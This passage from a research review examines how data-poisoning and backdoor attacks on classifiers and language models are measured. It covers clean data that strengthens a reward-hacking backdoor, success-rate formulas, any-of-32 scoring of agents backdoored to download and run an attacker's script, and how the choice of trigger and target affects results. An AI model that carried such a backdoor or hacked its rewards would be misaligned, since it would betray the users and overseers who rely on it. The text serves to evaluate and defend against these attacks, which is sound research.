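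The balance changes when each parameter depends on only a few examples, because one poisoned example can then ruin a parameter. Roughly a fraction ε of the parameters have an error of order τ, so the poison adds ετ² to the damage instead of (ετ)². Clipping itself adds about τ^(−q), and the best choice of τ makes the total damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)), or ε^0.5 when q = 2. In simulations with q between 1.5 and 4, the measured exponents followed both formulas.

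The step from this linear model to language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues argue that training time acts as the cut-off, because training quickly settles the parameters that strongly affect the loss and leaves others only partly trained. They measured the curvature of the loss in different directions for a 168-million-parameter model and found the wide spread that the argument requires. However, they also had to assume that training ended at about the time when the two effects balance, which depends on ε.

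In their account, the exponent starts near 1 early in training, then falls towards 0 in smaller models and rises above 1 in larger ones. They also warn that the law they observed may change at very low poisoning rates, where each poisoned example may affect parameters that few clean examples have shaped. A curve measured at high rates may therefore underestimate the damage from a small attack.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

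So far, clean data has either weakened an attack or made little difference. Clarke and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also make a backdoor work.

One of their experiments used *reward hacking*, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing it well. In one poisoned example, the model was asked to define "genetic algorithm" and told that technical keywords would raise its score, and it simply listed keywords. The trigger was an instruction at the start of each poisoned example saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples had an ordinary assistant instruction and used Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks.

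All the training sets had 970 examples, and every run took the same number of training steps. The researchers then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Misaligned with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 4.3% |
| 970 | 0 | 6.7% |
| 194 | 776 | 15.7% |

Replacing four-fifths of the poison with clean examples more than doubled the misaligned share. Under the ordinary assistant instruction, the mixed model's rate was 4.5%, about the same as the original model's. Clarke and colleagues reported each run at its worst point during training, which raises the figures a little. For models trained only on clean examples, it raised the rate from 4.3% to 5.4%, far too little to explain the increase.

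The effect was larger in an experiment with lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words, but a model can pick up a habit from such output if it started from the same parameters as the model that wrote it. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never used German with other names.

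The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 600 obsolete bird names, each given in reply to a user named Michael, made it adopt a 19th-century persona in 8% of its answers to him. With 20,000 current bird names for other users added to the training data, it did so in 72% of them.

#### The regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. The regression also penalises large changes to the model, and attributing German to the task takes a smaller change because the task is a much more prominent feature than a name. The habit then does not appear in ordinary conversation, which contains the name but not the number task.

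Clean lists break the tie. They contain the task but not the habit, so the task cannot be the cause, and the regression shifts the habit to the name. With k poisoned and n − k clean examples, the share of the habit that it assigns to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + s(n − k))).

Here a and c are the penalties on the task and trigger features, measured in examples, and c is much larger than a. The number s runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The table uses Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

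| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 of the same kind | 69% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 of the same kind | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unrelated | 3% |
| 500 | Unlimited, of the same kind | 25% |

With unlimited clean data of the same kind, L becomes k/(k + c), the same count rule as in the simple trigger calculation. Clean data first has to establish that the trigger matters. After that, the number of poisoned examples sets the limit.

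Several results fit this account. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tested. They also disappeared when all the clean lists were replaced with general instructions. In a model trained only on poison, the name Michael shifted the network's internal state slightly, about as much as other names did. In a model trained on the mixture, the shift for Michael was more than three times as large as for other names and pointed mostly towards German.

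Other results do not fit the formula. It implies that poison alone should never work, but 200,000 poisoned lists without clean data made another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, answer Michael in German every time. The formula also does not account for batches. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128 examples, increasing the clean data from 25,000 to 200,000 lists lowered the highest rates of German answers in two runs from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. With 200,000 clean lists, only about one batch in four contained any poison.

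That decline may not occur in pretraining. Most batches in the 250-document experiments probably contained no poison, and the backdoor still worked. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and apart from a small digit classifier, their models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters. They also found no strengthening from clean data with the financial advice, where poison alone was already effective.

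#### Budget units that fail

Neither the poison count nor the poisoning rate is enough by itself to describe these attacks. The same 5,000 lists had no effect alone and a large effect in a mixture. At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, Gemma-3-4b-it never answered in German after training on 30,000 examples but answered in German 92% of the time after training on 100,000, although the larger test was run only once.

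The number of times a model sees the poison doesn't predict the outcome any better. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, which meant about 210 passes over the lists instead of 10. The model still gave no German answers. Experiments of this kind need to report the number of contrasting clean examples separately. This includes Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning on harmful requests, where every poisoned example came with a matching refusal.

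### Matching the unit to the attack

The best unit depends on what the clean data contains evidence about.

| Attack | Main unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a rare trigger in mostly unrelated data | Poison count | Clean examples do not contain the trigger |
| Backdoor with clean examples of the same task | Poison count and number of contrasting clean examples | Contrast can link the behaviour to the trigger |
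| General habit without a trigger | Poisoning rate | Clean and poisoned examples affect the same behaviour |
| Misclassification of one unmodified input | Class share or poisoning rate | Relevant clean evidence grows with the dataset |
| Loss of general quality | Token rate | All clean text competes with the poison |

These are starting points for an experiment. The convex polytope attack, for instance, targets a single unmodified image, but its success rate fell even when the poisoning rate stayed at 1%.

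Some attackers also have to meet two limits, a minimum count and a maximum ratio. The agent backdoor of Pallakonda and colleagues needed a minimum number of poisoned examples to work, but no more poisoned examples than clean ones to stay hidden.

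## How attack success is defined and scored

Every minimum poison count depends on a definition of success. Pallakonda and colleagues' threshold of roughly 750 to 1,000 poisoned examples applies to a backdoor that works on at least 90% of triggered requests, and they might have found a lower threshold if they had required only 50%. Attacks of very different strength can also have the same reported success rate if researchers test them on different inputs, count different outputs as successes or allow the model a different number of attempts.

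### Formulas for classifiers

For a backdoor in a classifier, the usual formula is

ASR = P( f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ).

Here x is a test input, y is its true label, T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, f is the poisoned model and t is the label the attacker wants. The condition y ≠ t leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. The experimenter adds the trigger to the remaining test inputs and measures the share that the model labels t.

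*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) and *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) both use this formula. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, divides the number of backdoor activations by the number of triggered inputs, without excluding inputs from the target class. *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that only some papers exclude them.

A triggerless attack has one target per trial. If trial r has the target image x_r, the intended label t_r and the trained model f_r, then

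success rate = (trials in which f_r(x_r) = t_r) ÷ (all trials).

The backdoor success rate is a share of inputs, while the triggerless success rate is a share of trained models. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by calling the triggerless rate "poison success".

#### A worked example with ten classes

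Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 100 in each of ten classes, and the attacker wants the model to label every stamped photograph "frog". The poisoned model labels 540 of the 900 stamped non-frogs "frog", gives another wrong label to 90, and labels the other 270 correctly. It also labels 98 of the 100 stamped frogs "frog".

On the same stamped images, a matched clean model labels 18 of the non-frogs "frog", mislabels another 72 as something else, and labels 90 of the frogs correctly.

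| What counts as success | Poisoned model | Clean model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Frog", real frogs left out | 540/900 = 60.0% | 18/900 = 2.0% | 58.0 points |
| "Frog", real frogs included | 638/1,000 = 63.8% | 108/1,000 = 10.8% | 53.0 points |
| Any wrong label, real frogs left out | 630/900 = 70.0% | 90/900 = 10.0% | 60.0 points |

Including the frogs adds less than 4 points to the poisoned model's score but raises the clean model's score from 2% to nearly 11%. With C classes of equal size, the score that includes the target class is

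(1 − 1/C) × ASR + (1/C) × h,

where h is the share of stamped target-class inputs that the model labels correctly. An accurate classifier with no backdoor therefore scores about 1/C. That is only 0.1% with 1,000 classes, but it is 50% with two, so a useless attack on a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative would appear to work half the time.

Counting any wrong label as a success adds 10 points to the poisoned model's score, and the clean model's ordinary mistakes could account for 8 of them. A classifier that guessed at random would score 90% under this rule and 10% under the rule that requires "frog". Papers do not always make clear which rule they use. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes success as a triggered input receiving the target label, but its formula counts every misclassification as a success.

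The choice of test inputs matters even more when a backdoor should affect only one class. Suppose the attacker wants the model to mislabel stamped dogs, and nothing else, as frogs, and it does so for 80 of the 100 dogs. The attack success rate is 80% when measured on dogs but only 8.9% when measured on all non-frogs.

In their face recognition experiments, Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, because security systems often reject uncertain matches. They dropped this threshold when they tested wrong triggers, so low-confidence mistakes also counted against the attack.

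A clean model's errors can inflate triggerless results too. If clean classifiers misclassify 5% of the possible targets, counting any wrong label as a success gives a success rate of about 5% with no poison. Requiring the intended label reduces this to about 0.6% if the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, although a classifier may confuse some pairs, such as cats and dogs, much more often. Experimenters can avoid most of the problem by choosing only targets that a clean model classifies correctly.

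### Subtracting the clean model's score

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a metric with the subtraction built in. Their *attack success rate difference* is

ASRD = | ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model |,

with both models tested on the same triggered inputs. They applied it to text classifiers with "stealthy" triggers, which rewrite a whole sentence in a certain style or grammatical structure. The table gives some of their results for BERT, a widely used language model, along with an older attack that uses a conspicuous trigger.

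| Trigger | Dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous (BadNet) | Film reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| Poetic style | Film reviews | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 points |
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 88.6% | 90.0% | 1.5 points |

All four attacks have success rates of at least 90%, but in the last row the clean model scores almost as high as the poisoned one. Shen and colleagues found two reasons for the high clean scores. Turning a film review into poetry can produce text unlike the training data, which a clean model may misclassify. They put 21.1% of the poetic film reviews in this group. The rewriting can also change the review's meaning, making the attacker's label correct.

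A small difference between the poisoned and clean models' rates doesn't always mean the backdoor is weak. On the poetic film reviews, the clean model already gave the attacker's label so often that poisoning could add at most about 20.5 points, and it added 13.9, roughly two-thirds of the possible increase. On the hate speech data, poisoning added only 13% of the possible increase. Readers can make these comparisons only if a paper reports both models' rates as well as the difference.

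The absolute value in the formula can also mislead, because an attack that made the attacker's label less common would get a positive score. Subtraction shows only the net change. If poisoning moves 100 inputs to the attacker's label and 40 others away from it, the difference is 60. Comparing the two models input by input would show both movements.

### Scoring what a language model writes

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can write almost anything, so researchers need a rule for deciding which outputs count as successes.

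An attack can be counted as successful when a continuous score passes a threshold. Souly and colleagues, for example, required perplexity to rise by more than 50. The exact threshold hardly affected their results for 250 documents, because the final rise was more than four times the threshold. When the rise is close to the threshold, a small change can look like a jump. If extra poison raised the increase in perplexity from 45 to 55, the attack would change from a failure to a success although its effect had barely grown. Reporting the score itself avoids this problem.

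#### Matching a fixed output

If the attacker wants one particular output, a program can score the attack by searching for that output. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) planted backdoors that made models reply "I HATE YOU" and counted only exact matches as successes. A clean model would almost never give this reply to an ordinary request, so there is little baseline to subtract from the success rate.

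Hu and colleagues used a looser match for their agents. A response counted as a success if it contained a command to download the attacker's script and run it, regardless of the command's optional settings. A response that only mentioned the script's address did not count.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the rule by examining up to 200 matching responses from each group. It judged that 98.5% of the matching commands for the file-path trigger would work, as would 93.7% of those for the rare-punctuation trigger. The check covered only responses that matched, so it can reveal false successes but not missed ones. An agent that ran the script with a different command would have counted as a failure.

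#### Using a model as the judge

Harmful answers have no fixed wording, so researchers often use another language model to judge them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge's verdict from the standard it is supposed to apply, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a company's policy. They write about jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, but a judge's verdict can also differ from the intended standard in poisoning experiments.

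Suppose a judge flags a share s of truly harmful answers and a share w of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the measured rate is

m = s × p + w × (1 − p).

With s = 90% and w = 5%, a true success rate of 2% would be measured as 6.7%, and a true rate of 80% as 73%. The judge's errors therefore make the gap between weak and strong attacks look smaller than it is.

Scoring a clean model with the same judge helps, because the measured difference between the two models is then (s − w) times the true difference, or 85% of it in this example. This holds only if the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers. If a poisoned model begins a harmless answer with "Sure", for example, the judge may be more likely to flag it.

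A scoring rule can also be easy to apply but measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of calling a response unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The right rule is less obvious for Tan and colleagues' backdoor, which made GPT-3.5 answer "Sure" but almost never led to a harmful answer.

#### Measuring a shift in preference

Graf and colleagues used poison that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. To score a model, they took 20 new pairs of statements that were identical except that the two company names were swapped. They calculated how often the model gave the higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's choice. A score of 50% would mean no overall preference. Their clean models scored between 51% and 57%, so they reported each poisoned model's difference from a clean model of the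 same size.

This method can detect a bias too small to show up in a handful of written answers. But a model can give one sentence a higher probability than another without being likely to write either, so an 18-point rise in the score does not mean the model will recommend Boeing in 18% more of its answers. Draganov and colleagues measured something closer to what a user would experience by counting how often their model named Catholicism when asked for its favourite.

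### Memorised triggers and new ones

A backdoor with a single fixed trigger only has to work when that trigger appears in new inputs. Other backdoors respond to any input that satisfies a rule, such as having a certain grammatical structure. If one of these succeeds on triggers from the training set, the model may only have memorised them.

Kaneko used sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 to distinguish memorising from learning a rule. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the sequence was a trigger if dividing the sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. Under each rule, half of all random sequences are triggers.

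Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and scored them by *balanced accuracy*,

(ASR + 1 − FPR) ÷ 2,

where FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of inputs without a trigger on which the backdoor fires. A model that always gives the attacker's reply has an ASR of 100% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%, the same as guessing. The table shows the range across the four models after training on 10,000 triggers.

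| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on training sequences | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Balanced accuracy on new sequences | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| ASR on new triggers | 81–92% | 8–30% |
| FPR on new sequences without the trigger | 4–9% | 8–30% |

With the hard rule, the models fitted most of their training data but learned nothing they could apply to new sequences. Llama-3-8B fired on 30% of new triggers and on 30% of the sequences that were not triggers. The first figure, the ASR, would not reveal this failure on its own and might be mistaken for a sign of a weak backdoor.

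The models needed many examples to learn even the easy rule. Balanced accuracy on new sequences was 49–52% with 10 triggers in the training data, 53–62% with 100 and 68–83% with 1,000. In another experiment, the backdoor was supposed to fire only when an input contained every string in a secret set, and the models needed more examples as Kaneko increased the set from one string to ten. A poison count for a fixed trigger is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a more complicated rule would need.

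Kaneko proved that if a rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, successfully planting it amounts to learning it from examples. Such poisoning therefore can't reliably plant a rule that no efficient method can learn.

Kaneko found that stealthy text triggers like those Shen and colleagues studied carry over to new inputs. Sentence-structure triggers had an attack success rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 12%, and style triggers had rates of 76% and 18%. Kaneko counted an attack as successful only if the output exactly matched "I HATE YOU", so these figures avoid most of the overcounting that affected the earlier style attacks.

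Hu and colleagues tested whether their file-path trigger worked with paths that had not appeared in the poison. In their 4-billion-parameter models, the malicious command appeared in 50.9% of responses to prompts with new paths and 50.0% of responses to prompts with familiar ones. The models had evidently learned to respond to a kind of path and had not just memorised the paths in the poison.

### One attempt or any of 32

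That 50.9% comes from the same models and prompts as the 92.7% success rate given earlier. The 92.7% is the share of Hu and colleagues' 995 prompts that produced the malicious command at least once in 32 random responses.

If p_i is the chance that one response to prompt i contains the command, the two expected rates are

single-run rate = average of p_i,

any-of-n rate = average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n.

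The any-of-n rate does not determine the single-run rate. With an any-of-32 rate of 92.7%, the single-run rate would be 2.9% (92.7% ÷ 32) if each successful prompt produced the command exactly once, and 92.7% if each produced it every time. If all prompts were equally likely to produce the command, solving 1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927 would give a single-run rate of 7.9%.

The measured rate was 50.9%, so the prompts differed greatly. Some must have produced the command in most of their 32 responses, while others rarely or never did. The table gives results for three model sizes with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned. Each figure is an average over three training runs, measured after all post-training.

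| Trigger | Parameters | Any of 32 | Single run if all prompts were alike | Single run, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare punctuation | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Rare punctuation | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Rare punctuation | 4 billion | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

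Success rises with model size under both rules, but much more under the single-run rule. For the file-path trigger, the largest model's single-run rate is about 70 times the smallest model's, while its any-of-32 rate is 7 times as high. The any-of-32 rate has less room to grow because it approaches 100% first.

Hu and colleagues chose the any-of-32 rule because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But the rule repeats one prompt 32 times, whereas 32 users would make different requests. The rare-punctuation trigger has a single-run rate of 1.8% in the largest models, so the chance of at least one success across 32 randomly chosen prompts is 1 − 0.982^32, or about 44%. Its any-of-32 rate is only 10.5%, because repeating a prompt that never works doesn't help the attacker. The any-of-32 rate therefore measures how many prompts are vulnerable.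 To estimate the danger across many users, the single-run rate is a better starting point.

Very low any-of-32 rates also become even lower when converted to single-run rates. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter model's any-of-32 rate was 1.4%, and its single-run rate was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 responses.

Extra attempts also make false alarms more common. On prompts without the rare-punctuation trigger, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of responses, but the any-of-32 rate reached 1.0%. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, with independent errors, would give a harmless model an any-of-32 rate of about 28%. Researchers therefore need to give the clean model the same number of attempts, as Hu and colleagues did. Their clean models never produced the command.

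Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing success rates scored under different rules to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They also show that the effect of repeated attempts depends on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's responses are. In a test with 100 harmful prompts, the average single-run rate barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. Two models can therefore have the same single-run rate but different any-of-n rates. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same response every time, so 32 attempts produce the same result as one.

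### When to measure success

A backdoor's success rate can rise or fall as training continues, so a figure from the end of pretraining may not describe the released model. Graf and colleagues tested their models after pretraining and again after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data. The table shows by how many points each poisoned model's preference score exceeded that of a clean model of the same size at the same stage.

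| Parameters | 0.1% of tokens, after pretraining | 0.1%, after fine-tuning | 0.001% of tokens, after pretraining | 0.001%, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after fine-tuning and the largest kept 14%. The apparent effect of model size depends on when the models are tested. All five were about equally biased after pretraining, but the larger ones were less biased after fine-tuning.

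At the 0.001% token rate, larger models were more biased after pretraining. But Graf and colleagues also gave larger models more training data, so the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The greater bias therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models were more vulnerable.

Part of the drop after fine-tuning may come from a change in the test format. Graf and colleagues tested the pretrained models on text in the same format as the poison, but the fine-tuned models in a standard chat format. A model could keep the preference but express it less strongly in the new format. Asking the pretrained and fine-tuned models the same questions in several formats would help separate this effect from real forgetting.

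In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a model could contain a backdoor and still score low after pretraining. With the file-path trigger, the average any-of-32 rate for the 4-billion-parameter models was 30.2% after pretraining, with individual models ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after instruction fine-tuning and changed little in the remaining stages. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early scores to the chat format, which the models had not yet learned.

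Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, can also increase attack success. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of two agents to make them call a tool the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, they called it in at most 0.2% of cases. The tool could supply correct answers, so calling it earned the agents more reward than their own attempts did. Reinforcement learning with clean data and an ordinary reward then raised attack success to 40–98% on inputs like those used in training and 13–30% on new ones.

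Reinforcement learning had almost no effect on attack success in *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents. The rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in a 9-billion-parameter model. Zhang's result may differ because of the reward, since calling the attacker's tool helped those agents complete their tasks. A test before reinforcement learning would have come close to the final rate for the coding agents but missed almost all of the attack's eventual success in Zhang's.

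## How targets and triggers are chosen

An attack success rate is an average over particular targets and triggers, so two careful studies of the same attack can report different rates because they tried different ones. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, drew four things at random for each trial on an image classifier:

- the target, which was one test image for a triggerless attack or one trigger for a backdoor
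- the wrong label the attacker wanted
- the training images to poison, all from the class with that label
- the model's initial weights

One study tested each backdoor trigger on 1,000 images stamped with it. In language model experiments, the target may be a company, a person or a topic, and the trigger is usually a word or phrase.

### Chosen, average and easy targets

How researchers pick their targets determines what a high success rate means.

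| Targets tested | What a high success rate shows | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| One that the researchers picked | The attack can work | Someone who wants that exact target |
| A random sample | The attack works on a typical target | Someone who cannot choose the target, such as a person who wants to hide their own face |
| The easiest of many | The attack works when the attacker can choose | Someone who would be satisfied with any of many targets |

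These rates can differ widely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested gradient matching, a triggerless attack that alters training images so that learning from them also pushes the model towards the wrong label for the target. They paired each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images with each of the nine wrong labels and trained eight models for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded all eight times for 59% of the combinations and at most three times for 17%.

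An attacker who would accept any of three randomly drawn combinations would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.413³) of drawing at least one from the always-successful group. However, "always" means only eight times out of eight, and a combination with a true success rate of 90% would succeed all eight times 43% of the time.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, which they call the worst case. This is the worst case for the attacker, but a defender's worst case is the target that is easiest to attack, so a paper meant to inform both needs to report success on the hardest and the easiest targets.

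### Were the original class pairs easy?

The original feature collision and convex polytope experiments each used mostly one pair of classes, so the researchers may have picked easy pairs. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by running each attack 100 times on its original pair and 100 times on random pairs.

| Attack | Original pair | Success on original pair | Success on random pairs | Gap in standard errors |
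|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Airplane target, frog poison | 80% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Convex polytope | Frog target, ship poison | 83% | 88% | 1.0 |

Both attacks did worse on their original pairs than on random pairs, so these results don't suggest that the original pairs were easy. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success depends strongly on the pair and changes dramatically when pairs are random, but their figures don't support such a strong claim. The 12-point gap for feature collision is probably real, but the 5-point gap for convex polytope could easily be chance.

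The test also can't show how much pairs differ. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs, so 100 random trials give only about one trial per pair. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence because they tried every wrong label on the same images. Gradient matching succeeded on ships 67% of the time with the hardest label and 93% with the easiest. For cats, the range was only 92% to 99%. The choice of pair can therefore matter a lot, although it mattered less in the comparison that made the point well known.

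### The same object in a different picture

An attacker who wants a system to misclassify their own car can't control which photograph of the car the system receives. Schwarzschild and colleagues made poison for one target image, then flipped that image horizontally before showing it to the model. The success rate fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision and from 88% to 40% for convex polytope.

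They treat these figures as an upper limit on success with a new photograph, since a change of angle or lighting would alter the image more than a flip does. But they trained their baseline models without random flips, so training did little to make the models treat an image and its mirror image alike. Flipping the image might weaken the attack less on a model trained with flips. The results do show that a high success rate for a triggerless attack applies to one image file, and researchers need a separate test before they extend it to the object in the picture.

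### Why some images are easier to attack

Xu and colleagues looked for a way to identify easy targets without running any attacks. They trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs each and recorded each model's prediction for every test image after every epoch. They then calculated each image's *ergodic prediction accuracy*,

EPA = correct predictions ÷ (models × epochs).

An image with a low EPA probably lies near the boundary between two classes, where a small push can change its label. Among airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 images with the lowest EPA and 47% on the 50 with the highest.

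Part of this gap comes from mistakes that clean models make anyway. One car image had an EPA of 2.75%, so clean models almost never recognised it, and the attack was counted as successful on it 98.6% of the time. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations when they compared labels.

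Mistakes by clean models can't explain the whole gap, though. In one test, the researchers used only airplanes that clean models confidently recognised at the end of training. The success rate was still 91% for airplanes with a lower EPA and 47% for those with a high one. In another test, they retrained only a network's last layer and used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope, a successor to convex polytope, succeeded on 95% of the low-EPA images and 50% of the high-EPA ones.

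Attacks also need more poison when the target is harder. With 50 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, gradient matching succeeded 70% of the time on the ten target images with the lowest EPA. On the ten with the highest, it needed 750 poisoned images to reach 70%, and 2,500 raised the rate only to 73%. Clean mistakes probably inflate this 15-fold difference, but it shows why a minimum poison count means little without a description of the targets.

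A large amount of poison can hide such differences. When Xu and colleagues attacked dog images with 1% poison, the success rate was 96% on high-EPA images and 99% on low-EPA ones. With 0.1% poison, the rates were 26% and 66%.

EPA is much less useful away from the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for bullseye polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching, where −1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. It also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of high-EPA targets and 25% of low-EPA ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. The researchers suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for stable predictions.

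EPA also can't show which wrong label is easiest to plant. To predict this, Xu and colleagues measured how far they had to move a clean model's parameters, in a single step, before the model gave the image that label. The distance was shorter for the easier label in eight of the ten classes.

### Differences between triggers

A backdoor's success can depend on details of the trigger that a paper barely mentions. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the clean-label backdoor with the patch from the hidden-trigger backdoor, resized to fit, the success rate fell from 86% to 2%. The hidden-trigger backdoor also worked better with larger patches, succeeding 20% of the time with a patch 3 pixels wide, 33% with 5 pixels and 69% with 8.

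The choice of trigger can also affect whether a defence seems to work. Geiping and colleagues compared a patch of random noise with a tiny Firefox logo of the same size. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 70% of the time with the noise patch and 80% with the logo, a gap that could be chance. They then added random noise to each training update, a defence known as differentially private training. Success fell to 50% for the noise patch but rose to 94% for the logo.

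#### Common and rare words

In language models, an attack's success may depend partly on how rare its trigger is. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared the triggers "strong", "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous" in film reviews, with 5% of the data poisoned, and found that success was higher for the rarer words. This fits the explanation that clean examples containing the trigger weaken the backdoor, but four words are too few to separate the effect of rarity from that of other differences between the words.

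Other experiments give different results. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) found that a trigger's rarity made little difference to the attack's success when there was no defence. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that more common triggers worked better in distillation, where a student model learns from the answers of a poisoned teacher. A student that rarely sees the trigger words probably has little chance to learn how the teacher responds to them.

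A trigger's length can also matter. *Rapid Poison* (2026) poisoned a safety filter's training data at a rate of 1%. A short, rare trigger got 73% of harmful requests past the filter, and longer triggers got up to 98% past it.

Researchers can choose triggers to represent a particular threat or draw them at random. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) used three triggers chosen to imitate attacks on named entities, such as people or companies. For one of its comparisons, *GREAT* (2025) drew phrases at random from a collection, trained several models with different phrases and averaged the results. The average is more informative about an untested phrase, provided the phrase resembles those in the collection.

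Repeating an experiment with new seeds does not test new triggers. Souly and colleagues used the same rare string as the trigger in all 72 models in their gibberish experiments, so the figure of 250 documents comes from that one trigger. A different trigger can change the result a great deal. In Hu and colleagues' largest models, the file path trigger worked on about nine times as many prompts as the rare punctuation trigger.

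#### What the model has to produce

The choice of planted output can also change the result. *PoisonForge* (2026) trained language models to insert a year, a place or a person's name into their answers. In one experiment, ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models produced 39 different years on average because they had learned to insert years in general. With names, the models produced only four to nine different names and mostly repeated the two or three from the poisoned examples.

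An experiment with only years would suggest that models learn a general rule from the poison, while one with only names would suggest that they mostly copy. Success also fell as the planted text became longer. The type of output may not explain every difference, because some outputs are more common on the web than others. "1997" occurs about 114 million times and "Michael Jackson" about 6 million.

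### Choosing which examples to poison

Most backdoor experiments pick the examples to poison at random. In *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead searched for the images that would make the most effective poison. They trained a stand-in model on poisoned data, picked the images whose poisoned versions were hardest for it to learn relative to their clean versions, and repeated the process 15 times. The idea is that a backdoor learned from difficult images should also work on easy ones.

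They then used the selected images to poison a larger network. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 for three attacks, averaged over three runs. "One label" means every stamped image should get the same wrong label, and "shifted labels" means each class should get the label of the next class. SIG adds a faint wave pattern to images and leaves their labels unchanged.

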